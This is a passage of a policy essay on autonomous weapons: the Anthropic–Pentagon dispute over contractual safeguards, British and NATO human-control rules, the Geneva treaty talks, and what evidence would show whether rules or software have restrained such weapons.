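### The dispute with Anthropic

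A company that supplies the software can impose its own limits. Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in its operations against Iran. In January 2026, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures.

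Anthropic gave two reasons, according to NDTV. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first reason could stop applying as the models improve, but the second would not. Taken literally, the second is also stricter than the directive, which allows a supervised gun to fire without anyone's approval.

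The June memorandum makes the government's case most clearly, though it doesn't name Anthropic. It states that no company should be able to disable, change or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The memorandum bases accountability on the chain of command, from elected leaders down to the people who carry out a mission. It also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

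Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides when AI can start choosing targets. They may have disagreed very little about current practice, since the Pentagon maintains that its AI doesn't choose targets. Anthropic's clause would have stayed in force even if the Pentagon rewrote the directive or a deputy secretary waived the review. The company considers a contractual safeguard worth having for that reason, but the government sees it as giving a private firm a veto over lawful military decisions.

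Such a clause restrains a military only while it cannot get equally good software elsewhere. The memorandum orders agencies to get the most advanced models from several vendors, which would weaken the effect of any one company's refusal. Most of the weapons described so far also do not depend on a model like Anthropic's; the Harpy, for example, needs only a receiver and a list of radar signals to find its targets.

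### Britain's written requirement

Britain's written policy goes further than that of the United States. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British rules from November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", and the wider policy behind them refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles are closer to the American ones and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

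Britain has been debating whether to drop its requirement for human control. How much this would change is unclear, because the requirement varies with context and so already allows a lot. The Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which can search an area and select which armoured vehicle to hit, was in British service by 2017. If the government considers this missile compatible with meaningful human control, it must think a person can exercise that control before launch, by choosing the area and the type of target.

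Dropping the requirement could affect operators more than it affects which weapons Britain buys. An officer who wants a second analyst to check targets, or a slower pace of approvals, can now cite a written duty. Without it, the officer would have to rely on the laws of war, which don't specify how many people must check a target.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The meetings were informal until 2017, when a formal group of experts took over. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban.

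Supporters of a treaty argue that software can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and that it may be hard to hold anybody responsible if a machine picks the wrong target. The Red Cross adds that the user doesn't know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls such weapons "morally repugnant".

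Supporters of a treaty may want different ones, depending on why they object to these weapons. A better sensor would answer part of the argument about risk to civilians, but not Guterres's argument that it is wrong to let machines choose whom to kill. A treaty based on the risk to civilians could permit a weapon that finds and attacks radars in an empty desert. One based on Guterres's argument would focus on weapons that target people.

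The United States doesn't support a ban. In a 2018 paper, it argued that weapons that automatically identify, select and engage targets can hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. The argument is strongest for tracking and guidance, as the drones in Ukraine show. But a military can use accurate guidance and still have a person choose the target. Letting software choose reduces harm only if it chooses better than people would, or if the realistic alternative is cruder, such as shelling the whole area.

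Russia's main objection to a treaty is that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and needs no addition. That law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know about a particular target. Supporters of a treaty want to settle that question.

A treaty restricting autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because wreckage rarely shows whether a weapon was operating autonomously. Armies could find it hard to prove that they had complied, and good evidence of violations might never emerge.

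The talks run by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. As of 2023, the Harvard clinic listed ten countries that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons and had resisted negotiating a binding treaty: the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran, Turkey, South Korea, Australia and Britain. The Harpy, the Kargu-2, the Korean sentry guns and the V2U all come from countries on this list. A treaty without these countries would bind mainly states that don't make such weapons, though it could still affect exports and public opinion.

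Washington has preferred a voluntary approach. Its 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI had 58 endorsements by November 2024.

In November 2026, governments in the Geneva talks agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding, so it could be a treaty or another declaration.

### Did the rules cause the restraint?

The timing is evidence against the directive as a general explanation. When the Pentagon exempted supervised defensive weapons in 2012, it accepted what the US Navy had already done for three decades. Lockheed Martin added an operator's link to LOCAAS at least six years before the directive.

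Other countries' behaviour also suggests that something besides government rules has restrained autonomous weapons. American directives did not apply to Russia or China, yet Boulanin and Verbruggen found no self-targeting loitering munition of Russian or Chinese design in service in 2017, although China had reportedly copied the Harpy. Buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for a human in the loop even though no treaty required it.

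This comparison is a better test of the directive than of other rules. Russia and China are also subject to the laws of war, and their officials may have worried about bad publicity too. If either of these restrained every country equally, comparing countries wouldn't reveal it.

There is better evidence that reviews cause delays. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to approve counter-drone weapons faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should now finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risks. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation.

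Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the senior review, because an operator supervises them and they shoot at machines. If ordinary reviews were so slow that the defense secretary had to order officials to speed them up, two more rounds of review, each with three senior officials, could plausibly deter a programme manager. But no public figures show how long the reviews took before the memo or how many programmes were abandoned.

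Stigma can change what companies are willing to say, as STM's denial about the Kargu after the UN report on Libya suggests. A company can respond to bad publicity by leaving out the autonomous mode or by keeping quiet about it. If companies keep quiet, stigma would make fewer autonomous weapons publicly known without reducing how many exist.

Ukraine may be the best example of a government rule that has restrained autonomous weapons. It has a strong military motive to use them and drones that can already recognise some targets, but its policy apparently forbids drones to choose human targets. Officials have talked to drone makers about loosening the policy, which suggests that it has some effect. However, the ban could partly reflect commanders' doubts about the software, in which case they would hesitate to use the drones this way even if the ban were lifted.

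### What evidence would separate the explanations

A change in the rules can help show whether the rules or the software had been limiting use, because the software stays much the same in the weeks before and after. If Ukraine lifted its ban and attacks on people by self-targeting drones rose sharply within a month, the ban had probably been holding them back. A slow rise that followed improvements in recognition would suggest that the software had been the limit. Britain could offer a similar test if it drops its requirement.

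A new version of the American directive would be harder to interpret, because it would arrive alongside faster procurement and perhaps a new command. Exempt weapons could serve as a comparison, since they would benefit from the general push but not from an easier senior review. Suppose that the Pentagon abolished the senior review and that the number of new programmes changed as follows. (The figures are invented.)

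| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons that were already exempt | 10 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons that had needed the review | 2 | 9 |

The number of programmes exempt from the review grew by half. If the others had grown at the same rate, there would have been three of them instead of nine, so abolishing the review would account for about six. This estimate would be too high if the military had also developed a special need for weapons that search for targets, for example because it expected jamming in a war over long distances. A comparison with an ally that faced the same enemy and kept its rules would help to check this.

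Where armies use a weapon could show whether law restrains them. An army held back only by poor target recognition would probably start using weapons that select their own targets in towns as soon as they pass its tests there. If law is the restraint, the army would probably limit them to areas with few civilians for longer, even when the software performs well. Stigma probably matters most where others can see the weapon, so if it has an effect, export brochures would probably list fewer autonomous modes than the delivered software contains.

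The most useful records for judging the American review would be of programmes that never reached it. The annual reports to Congress should list the weapons that officials approved and deployed, but probably not those that a manager dropped, or redesigned to keep an operator, to avoid the review. The working group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior approval may have records of some of the dropped or redesigned weapons. Its files would be good evidence of deterrence if they showed that many teams asked about the review and then removed the autonomous mode, especially if the teams wrote that the review was the reason.
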